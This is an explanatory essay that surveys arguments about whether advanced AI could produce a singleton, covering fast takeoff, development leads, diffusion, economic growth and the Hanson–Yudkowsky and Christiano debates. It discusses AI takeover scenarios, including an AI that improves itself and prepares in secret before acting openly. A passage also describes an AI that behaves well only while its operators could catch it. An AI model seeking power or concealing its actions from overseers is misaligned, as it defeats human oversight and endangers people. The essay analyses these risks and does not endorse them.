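# What makes an AI singleton more or less likely: monopoly over development, takeoff speed, incentives to take power, and decentralisation

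## What a singleton is and which factors bear on its formation

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough that no rival can threaten it. No such order has ever existed on Earth. Advanced AI might make one possible, either by giving a government or company an overwhelming advantage or by becoming the dominant power itself. How likely that is depends a good deal on how many developers are at the frontier, how fast the technology advances, and what the leading developer wants.

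### Bostrom's definition

The word comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the agency at the top two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency could have both abilities and still leave most of life alone.

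The first power is a strict requirement. A government that ruled the whole Earth would not meet it if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Two singletons could still exist in the same universe, provided they were too far apart to affect each other.

Within those limits the concept is broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. In Bostrom's account, a moral code could also produce one, without any ruler. Suppose the code tells its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow it, and cheating is easy enough to detect and punish, the remaining outsiders do better by joining, so the code spreads to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to make them pursue common goals at the level of world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.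 He says the same of a world in which all advanced cultures happen to arrive at the same values.

A singleton could also contain a huge variety of people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. All these kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, situations like an arms race where everyone would gain from joint restraint but each party gains by breaking it.

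Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but his estimate covers every kind of singleton and sets no deadline. He bases it partly on the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, which has nothing to do with AI, so someone could accept his whole argument and still think an all-powerful machine improbable.

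### The AI singleton and the four factors

Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* uses a much narrower definition, in which an AI singleton is one AI so much stronger than every other that it can make its dominance permanent. This excludes the republic, the dictatorship and the moral code. Hendrycks contrasts a singleton with a diverse ecosystem of AIs of similar ability, where none can stay well ahead of the combined strength of the rest. Many other outcomes fall between these two and would not count as an AI singleton. For example, a handful of AIs might hold most of the power, or the top position might keep changing hands, as it has among human empires.

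The line between an AI singleton and human rule is less clear. Hendrycks also discusses a person who controls an AI singleton and uses it to lock in their own values, so in that usage a singleton could be somebody's tool. It seems better to reserve the term for an AI that itself holds decisive and lasting power over both humans and other AIs, because a takeover by an AI and a takeover by humans using AI have different causes, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other.

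The page *Distribution* on the textbook's companion website lists four factors that affect the likelihood of an AI singleton. A monopoly over AI development, a fast takeoff and incentives to capture power make a singleton more likely, while decentralised development makes it less likely.

According to Hendrycks, the number of powerful AIs depends on how many actors can independently build systems of similar capability. If only one can, its AI has no comparable rival. In a fast takeoff, an AI that suddenly pulls ahead could stop the others from going through the same process, whereas gradual progress would never give an AI that chance. He adds that a fast takeoff does not guarantee a singleton, since very powerful things can still be vulnerable to simple ones, as humans are to pathogens. An AI might also have an incentive to remove threats so that it can pursue its goals unimpeded. Hendrycks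 gives two reasons to expect decentralisation. Falling costs would let more actors develop AI, and many businesses would settle for a modest system because, for example, an AI for cooking fast food gains little from knowing advanced physics.

These are only hypotheses, though reasonable ones. Hendrycks gives no figures for them, and a mechanism that works in principle may be too weak to matter in practice.

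Monopoly over development and decentralisation are also nearly the same factor, since a monopoly is the opposite of decentralised development. But *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates the number of organisations that develop AI from the number of people who control what AIs do. A few companies could dominate development while millions of users direct the models towards different goals, including by fine-tuning them (training a finished model further for a particular purpose). Decentralised development is a stronger condition than wide use of a few companies' models, because it requires many independent developers, none controlling the others, who each build frontier AI (the most capable systems at the time).

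### Takeoff, lead and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years or more. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AI systems could build better AI systems, which would then be better at making further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop, known as an intelligence explosion, in 1965.

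A front-runner's lead is how far ahead it is of the next developer, usually measured in time. How much a lead matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. If two developers are six months apart and takeoff lasts ten years, the follower goes through most of it alongside the leader. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes months before the follower begins, which is the core of Bostrom's argument that speed favours a single winner. In *The polarity problem*, a draft paper that models the contest between a first and a second AI, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call this gap the lag and note that it shrinks as more projects join the race.

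Leads also shrink through technological diffusion, the spread of techniques by sale, publication, copying, staff moves or theft. Some developers speed this up by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Hendrycks observes that where information security is poor, every AI system is in effect open, because someone will leak or steal it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that some analysts expect espionage to make any national advantage short-lived.

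A lead becomes dangerous to everyone else when it amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, a phrase Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A state that could devastate every other country but would be devastated in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage, because the ability to destroy other countries is not enough to dominate them.

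Nuclear deterrence is therefore the obvious obstacle. According to Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, deterrence holds as long as the victim of a first strike is able and willing to retaliate, and the retaliation would cause harm the attacker cares about. A decisive advantage has to break at least one of those conditions, for instance by finding and destroying every missile and submarine, killing the leaders who would order retaliation, or building a defence that stops the surviving missiles. Whether AI could do any of this is one of the main disagreements. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them.

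An outcome is unipolar if one actor ends up with decisive power and multipolar if several independent actors hold it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the terms for the number of superintelligences that shape the future, while other writers use them for states or companies. The two outcomes would have very different consequences. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that many recent discussions of economics after human-level AI assume a world of many AIs, sometimes without stating it, because wealth and ownership lose their meaning where a single agent controls everything.

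### Three routes to a singleton

An AI could seize power for itself, people could use AI to seize power, or the existing powers could agree to create a common authority.

The first two routes start from similar expectations about the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, two of which agree that AI will soon become powerful enough to overwhelm all opposition. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will rule through it. The "extinction doctrine" holds that the superintelligence will escape its makers and that humanity will die out or lose power for good. The two camps disagree about whether the operators can keep such a system under control. Rendall and his co-authors write, in the terms of international relations, that a state with a decisive advantage could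 replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that an escaped AI might itself take the place at the top.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a detailed version of the human route. In this "Monopoly" strategy, a single American project gathers AI chips under emergency production law and secures sole possession of advanced AI. The paper argues against the strategy, partly because rivals could see the facility by satellite and attack it before the project succeeded. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends that governments make this route harder in advance by spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties.

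These two routes can be hard to tell apart from outside. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one faction on strategy and somehow ends up in charge. He made the suggestion in a comment under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book.

A singleton can also form by agreement, without any party defeating the others. Bostrom imagines support for a common authority growing gradually as global coordination problems become more pressing, with a catastrophe speeding up the process. The League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, both came out of world wars. For AI, Pimpale's example is an enforceable treaty that creates one joint international project and punishes countries that defect. The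 project's collective leadership would then hold a decisive strategic advantage.

Each of the four factors may therefore make a singleton more likely by one route and less likely by another. Takeoff speed matters much more if someone is trying to seize power than if governments are negotiating, although a very fast takeoff would leave governments no time to negotiate. Decentralised development plausibly makes a seizure harder, but many independent developers racing each other would also create a severe coordination problem, which Bostrom thinks would build support for a common authority.

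Forming a singleton by agreement also depends on whether people want one, and they disagree. A singleton could end arms races and the pressure on AI developers to rush, but if it turned bad, so would the whole civilisation, with no outside society left to intervene or take in refugees. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one, since at least some might be on our side, but they concede that humans could die as bystanders in wars between them.

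### Having the advantage, using it and keeping control

For a singleton to form through a seizure of power, an actor must gain the ability to dominate, choose to use it, and then keep control. The chance of all three steps happening cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so a strong argument about one step settles little by itself. Monopoly and takeoff speed mainly affect the first step, incentives mainly affect the second, and diffusion and decentralised development affect the first and third.

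The United States early in the Cold War is the standard example of a state that could have formed a singleton but did not. It alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Pimpale recounts that several hawks, some of them senior officers, wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. Dwight Eisenhower recoiled at the likely death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947.

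The American nuclear monopoly may never have been a decisive advantage. One commenter in Grace's reading group objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, that its air defences in 1945 were good, and that losing a few cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. Another replied that risk aversion would explain American restraint anyway, since a government facing even odds of global supremacy or destruction would probably decline the bet. If the first commenter is right, the episode shows less about self-restraint than people usually take from it.

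Pimpale would merge the second step into the first, counting an advantage as decisive only if the actor has the "plausible political will" to use it. A weapon that would kill nearly everyone might then qualify for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. This approach is sensible for ranking threats, but keeping ability and willingness separate is clearer for estimating likelihood, since an AI, a general and an elected government might have the same capability and do quite different things with it. An authority founded by treaty is a special case, because its members decide how it may use its power before it has any.

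Keeping control may be the hardest step to assess. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers from emerging. He also expects wider use of cryptography to work against singletons that rely on strong central control. Pimpale's test for lasting dominance is whether the leader can permanently halt its rivals' technological development while continuing its own. A state that passed this test against foreign rivals could still face domestic ones, and Amadori and his co-authors doubt that a state that won an AI race could be sure of staying stable internally.

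## The case that a fast takeoff leaves one AI in charge

The best-known reason to expect an AI singleton is that AI might improve itself so quickly that the first project to reach human level becomes unbeatable before a second gets there. Bostrom made this case in two chapters of *Superintelligence*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended a starker version in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution.

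### How AI research could speed itself up

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes his conclusion that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". His conclusion leaves open how long each round of improvement would take and how many machines would take part.

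Bostrom thinks that to start the process, a machine would mainly need to be good at things like programming, mathematics and computer science research, because it could then build whatever other skills it lacked. In *Hard takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expects the really fast phase to begin when an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard AI textbook.

Bostrom describes the speed of the process with a formula:

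rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of effort achieves little. Neither quantity has a unit, and Bostrom calls the formula merely qualitative. A takeoff could be fast because the effort grows or because the system becomes easier to improve.

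He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might fall around human level. The last obstacle to human-level AI might be a single insight, in which case the AI could jump from well below human ability to far above it. A system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read much faster could master the Library of Congress within weeks. And if the first human-level program ran on a PC, a million dollars would buy it thousands of times more hardware.

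The reading and hardware arguments have become much less convincing. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, from the same online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models did learn from much of the public internet long before they could do research, and the leading ones need large data centres. Bostrom accepted that the first human-level system might run on supercomputers that nobody could cheaply multiply. The case now rests mostly on the argument about optimisation power.

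The effort to improve an AI system comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. At first people do nearly all the work, and a promising project attracts more people. Later the system may pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than its project and the outside world combined. From then on, each gain in ability also increases the effort going into the next one.

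Bostrom illustrates the effect with two simple models. In one, recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, and the AI does all the work of improving itself, with optimisation power equal to its intelligence, *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, so intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals.

The other model assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Outside effort, *c*, stays constant and doubles the system's ability every 18 months, so d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. Once the AI adds its own effort at the crossover, d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. In the model, ability then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. A real system would reach physical limits first. The explosion also depends heavily on the assumption that the AI keeps getting easier to improve, which nobody has shown.

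Yudkowsky expects that once improvements feed back into the ability to make improvements, the process will either peter out or run away. He thinks gentle growth on a human timescale is unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter on his post objected that the equation for compound growth works with any growth rate, so no line separates fast growth from slow.

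The objection seems right about the argument's limits. Exactly exponential growth may be a special case, but growth slightly faster than exponential can still take decades to become dramatic. Yudkowsky also doubted that any mathematics could predict the trajectory of a takeoff, which makes it hard to rule out one lasting several years.

### Why the leader might finish alone

Bostrom measures takeoff as the time from human-level intelligence to "strong superintelligence", which is vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days, although he includes weeks in the fast range when he discusses competitors.

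Given the likely gap between rival projects, Bostrom expects a fast takeoff to leave one project alone in the lead and a slow takeoff to leave several. A moderate takeoff could go either way. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one.

Even projects whose takeoffs overlap could end up far apart in capability. In Bostrom's example, takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. With a two-month lead, though, the rival would already be a month past the crossover when the leader finished, and it is much less obvious that the leader could stop it.

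The early part of takeoff also gives the leader less of an advantage than the word suggests. Before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar pace, as Katja Grace points out in her reading group.

To estimate a typical gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

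| Technology | First superpower to succeed | Approximate months until the other followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years between leader and follower are typical, longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Espionage and public information often helped the follower. He still expects a lower limit on the average gap, partly because a rival that had backed the wrong approach might need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely. A reader in Grace's group doubted this, since a government with the leader's code could presumably just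 run it.

Six cases is a small sample, with three gaps of four months or less and three of at least three years. A gap of one month, as in human spaceflight, would not guarantee a single winner even if takeoff lasted only several weeks. All six were big engineering programmes, and software may spread differently. Bostrom's closest comparison is public-key cryptography. British government cryptographers had known two of its central ideas since the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. So a secret lead in pure ideas can last for years, at least when outsiders do not know there is anything to catch up with.

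### Three feedback loops

Good and Bostrom mostly treat AI improving AI as a single feedback loop. Forethought distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and other software, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, which eventually means automating everything from mining to running the factories.

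Forethought expects AI to automate them in that order, with each loop still running when the next begins. Its rough estimates measure growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Loops at work | Longest main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute | Who has power over the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
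| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the US |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | Also the chip supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| All three | Years to build new factories | About 90% | 10²³-fold using energy captured on Earth | Also much of the industrial base, probably including China and the Gulf states |

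The differences in the last column matter most for a singleton. A company with enough chips could run the software loop inside its own data centres without outside help. If the explosion were large enough, Forethought thinks power could become concentrated in one country or even one company. The loops through industry need machines, materials and factories controlled by many firms and governments, any of which might refuse to cooperate or demand something in return. These loops also take longer, which gives rivals time to respond.

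The software loop is also the least likely to sustain itself, which weakens the single-winner case. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, because each doubling then arrives sooner than the last. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could either produce an explosion or fizzle out. The percentages in the table leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the overall chances are lower.

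The delays matter as much as the strength of the loop. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of a runaway process with a nuclear chain reaction. If each fission causes an average of 1.0006 more, neutron output can double in a tenth of a second, but only because each generation lasts well under a thousandth of a second. If each generation of AI improvements took three months, doubling the rate of improvement at the same ratio would take almost 300 years. At one day per generation, it would still take about three years. An AI takeoff lasting days would therefore require a much stronger loop than this and very short delays.

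Short delays are possible. Developers can make some improvements to a finished model in a day without training a new one, and AI might find ways to shorten training itself. Forethought thinks it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. At that rate, the whole 10¹²-fold software gain, roughly 40 doublings, would take about six weeks. That would be fast enough for Bostrom's argument if the leader were several months ahead, but the daily doubling rate is a guess about the theoretical maximum, and progress would first have to accelerate to it.

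Forethought also describes a scenario in which the software loop runs rapidly but slows after roughly a thousandfold gain. Further progress then requires more chips and factories, so the leader might have a very capable AI and still depend on its suppliers.

### Leakage and the step to power

A strong feedback loop of software improvements would not leave one AI in charge if rivals could copy each improvement. Yudkowsky argued that they mostly could not, because AIs with different designs would store what they had learned in incompatible forms. Even two copies of the same program could develop different internal concepts for the same apple. An AI could modify its own code much more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI built another way, so improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would tend to stay with the AI that made them.

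Yudkowsky was describing the AI of 2008, when programs had little in common. Today's leading language models mostly share one basic design, the transformer, and developers can train one model on another's answers. The barrier to sharing insights between AIs therefore looks lower now. Yudkowsky allowed that AIs might one day share insights easily, and thought they would leave humans behind anyway. That outcome would be bad for humans but would not produce a singleton.

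Bostrom relies more on the gap between the leader and its followers, and on secrecy. Followers can usually copy a leader, but a follower that falls too far behind may not understand what it is copying or may lack the technology to use it. An AI might also keep secrets better than a human organisation because it has no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe or poach.

The leading project may not want to keep its advances to itself. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts the disagreements about takeoff, contrasts AI progress that developers sell as soon as they can with progress that stays inside a project. Selling favours an outcome with many powers, while hoarding could favour a single power if the leading project at some point stopped trying to maximise its income and put all its AI's work into self-improvement. A project that kept its algorithms secret but rented out its AI might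 still give rivals much of the benefit, since they could use the rented AI to build their own.

The last premise is that a much more intelligent AI would quickly gain power. Bostrom lists six relevant abilities: improving intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing wealth. An AI good enough at the first could use it to acquire the others. In his takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret and acts openly only once it is strong enough. He addresses why it would want power in a separate argument.

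The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are a popular precedent, because a few hundred men with better technology defeated empires of millions. Participants in Grace's reading group objected that the conquerors also had help from disease and many local allies. An AI might find human allies too, so the objection about allies weakens the comparison less than it first appears to. But the disease was luck, and it is hard to know how the Spanish would have done without it.

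Grace also notes that AI systems could be far more capable than humanity without any one of them having a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies. A single AI could end up in charge only if its copies acted together.

Paul Christiano was sceptical in a guest contribution to the same discussion, arguing that a small group with better technology usually still progresses more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that the team would only have to beat the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. By the same arithmetic, however, a developer spending $100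 billion would need only a roughly 100-fold increase to outcompete everyone else.

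## The case that power stays spread among many

Hanson disagreed with the lone-winner scenario because he thought most progress comes from many small innovations that firms across an economy make, copy and trade, so a project that shuts itself off loses more than it gains. Paul Christiano argued that many people will own slightly weaker AIs before anyone has an overwhelmingly powerful one. Other writers think slow adoption, or alliances against the leader, would keep power divided.

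### Many small innovations

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opens it with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and why adding an AI should make it more plausible.

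Hanson's closest real example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that it would have changed much if Engelbart had been able to visit the future and see modern software, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

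In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson frames the question as how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it arrives in a few big steps. In every academic field, the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but not an unusual one for computing. If AI progress comes mostly in small steps, no single discovery puts the leader far ahead.

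Hanson also listed conditions that spread success among competitors or concentrate it. Leaks and shared standards spread it, as does trade, since a winner that buys from other firms enriches them too. Success concentrates when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list, so the two mainly disagreed about which conditions would matter most for AI. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%.

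Yudkowsky replies to the Engelbart example that a mouse helps an inventor without changing the inventor's brain, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the inventor. This seems right and suggests a further problem for Hanson. If AI systems can do research, a company could run thousands of copies and produce the thousands of small insights in its own data centres. It would still lack the large community of users, which may or may not matter for AI research.

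AI progress has gone against many of Hanson's specific expectations. He guessed that emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, would come before AI that people wrote by hand. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and that most of the value would come from specialised tools. By 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, but general-purpose models were writing software and proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

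Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints fifteen of Hanson's reasons for doubting that one small team could take over. One is that the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, looks like a large single advance in design, but Google published it and competitors built on it. Hanson was much too sceptical about general AI, but so far he has been right that several firms would share in it.

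### First movers in farming and industry

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) counts perhaps four occasions when growth suddenly became much faster: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Those who started each one gained an advantage, but the advantage seems to have shrunk every time. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe.

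He suggests three causes. People have become better at sharing information, so an insight can spread without its discoverers displacing everyone else. Economies now depend on each other over larger areas, which makes it harder for a small group to displace its trading partners. And economies now double in fewer generations, so early adopters have fewer generations in which to outgrow the others.

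Hanson expects an abrupt transition, but he also expects many people to share in the growth. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* describes his finding that each past switch to faster growth took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. In 2008 he expected the next switch to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement in which the transition takes roughly a decade and the economy then doubles every few months or faster.

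A reader of the 2008 post objected that rivals could copy farming and industrial methods by looking at them, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. Yudkowsky objected that putting human brains, factories and self-improving AI in one category nearly assumes the conclusion, because each had different causes.

Four cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the early ones are alarming because humans did not share their gains with other primates. Hanson says that Western Europe gained substantially on outsiders, who may not have cared that Britain and France stayed roughly level. He concedes that the point about generations depends on how long a generation lasts, and an AI can be copied very quickly. His case is strongest if AI companies trade and swap workers as neighbouring countries do, and it weakens if one company can stop.

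### Weaker versions first

Christiano argues in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still transform the world. He therefore expects somebody to build the weaker version first and profit from it, so that by the time an incredibly powerful AI appears, its potential victims will have very powerful AIs of their own. This argument does not depend on innovations being small.

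The essay discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) gives the example of a company that can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would have been worth someone's while to raise half as much for an AI that merely transformed the world, because that investor would get six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to armies, because somebody could have bought a large military advantage earlier and used it to take the later project's property.

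Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily and still be too small a part of the economy to show up in total output until the last moment. In reply, a commenter on the same post assumed that AIs and people can do all the same work, so that total output is the sum of what each produces, and that AI output triples every year. On those assumptions, the economy first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only about 1% of what people did, so its growth over those four years almost doubled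 total output, and ordinary growth in human output completed the doubling.

This result depends heavily on AI output tripling each year. If it grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would first double within a single year as AI output rose from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times human output. AI would have added only about an eighth to the economy over the previous four years, so Christiano's prediction would fail. The prediction therefore requires AI's contribution to grow no faster than about threefold a year in this period, even if each AI is only a little better than the last.

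Yudkowsky denies that similar technology implies similar impact. He estimates that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano had already argued in the essay that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will work hard to make early AIs useful. Yudkowsky thinks this does not answer his objection, because the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities.

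Concealment is a more worrying example when considering who ends up in charge. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it misbehaved, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. A small improvement in ability could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour, without any useful warning from the weaker system. Christiano's argument is much stronger for abilities that developers can sell than for abilities that an AI would keep to itself.

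He was not certain of a slow takeoff either. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, he thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people held off on using AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day started.

Some of Christiano's expectations have held up well. In 2021 he predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming, which is roughly what happened. He also expected trillions of dollars to go into AI research and development. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) counts future spending by five companies, but its total includes data centres, energy, long leases and some unrelated items. Investment on this scale supports his claim that a small team can no longer surprise everyone by outspending its rivals, as he thought DeepMind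 had with Go.

He also expected AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, then perhaps double it again six months later and once more three months after that. METR, an independent evaluator, reported something close to the first doubling, though only at one company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of help from AI.

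The prediction about output has not been settled. World output was growing far more slowly than 19% a year in 2026, and Yudkowsky had expected growth to stay ordinary until an AI took over. If overwhelming AI arrives within a few years, the economy will have little time to double first. Even if the prediction came true, it would show only that growth was gradual, not that power was spread among many, because one company could own most of the AIs producing that growth.

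### Adoption and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power to change the world. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent more capable systems from gaining that power.

Before a new AI method can affect the whole economy, it has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, find that breakthroughs take decades to affect a whole economy.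 In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give AI access to important decisions only after it has proved reliable on minor ones. Owners can also audit it, monitor it and limit its permissions. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would therefore never be given control of a power station. Under these conditions, training a better model would not be enough to give any person or AI enormous power.

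The obvious objection is that a takeover does not depend on customers adopting AI. Yudkowsky agrees that regulation will hold back AI's economic effects, but expects this to last only until an AI can act without permission. An AI that stole computing power and improved itself in secret would not have to wait for factories to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that well-defended computers and AI tools for defenders would stop such an AI. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis and do not try to say what follows the world they describe, which are large omissions for a question about world domination.

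Developments in 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Adoption inside AI companies has been much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering looked modest, but Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) suggests that this is no longer true at one leading developer. Because an intelligence explosion would start in the AI industry, slow adoption in places like hospitals offers little reassurance.

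They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems had also taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. The prediction about teams has held so far, but it looks unlikely to hold much longer.

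### Alliances against the leader

The 2026 essay on AI "monotheism" and "polytheism" lists three conditions an AI would have to meet to become a singleton. Its capability would have to double in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. It would have to keep improving without further gains becoming too difficult too soon. It would also have to turn its intelligence into control before the rival went through the same process.

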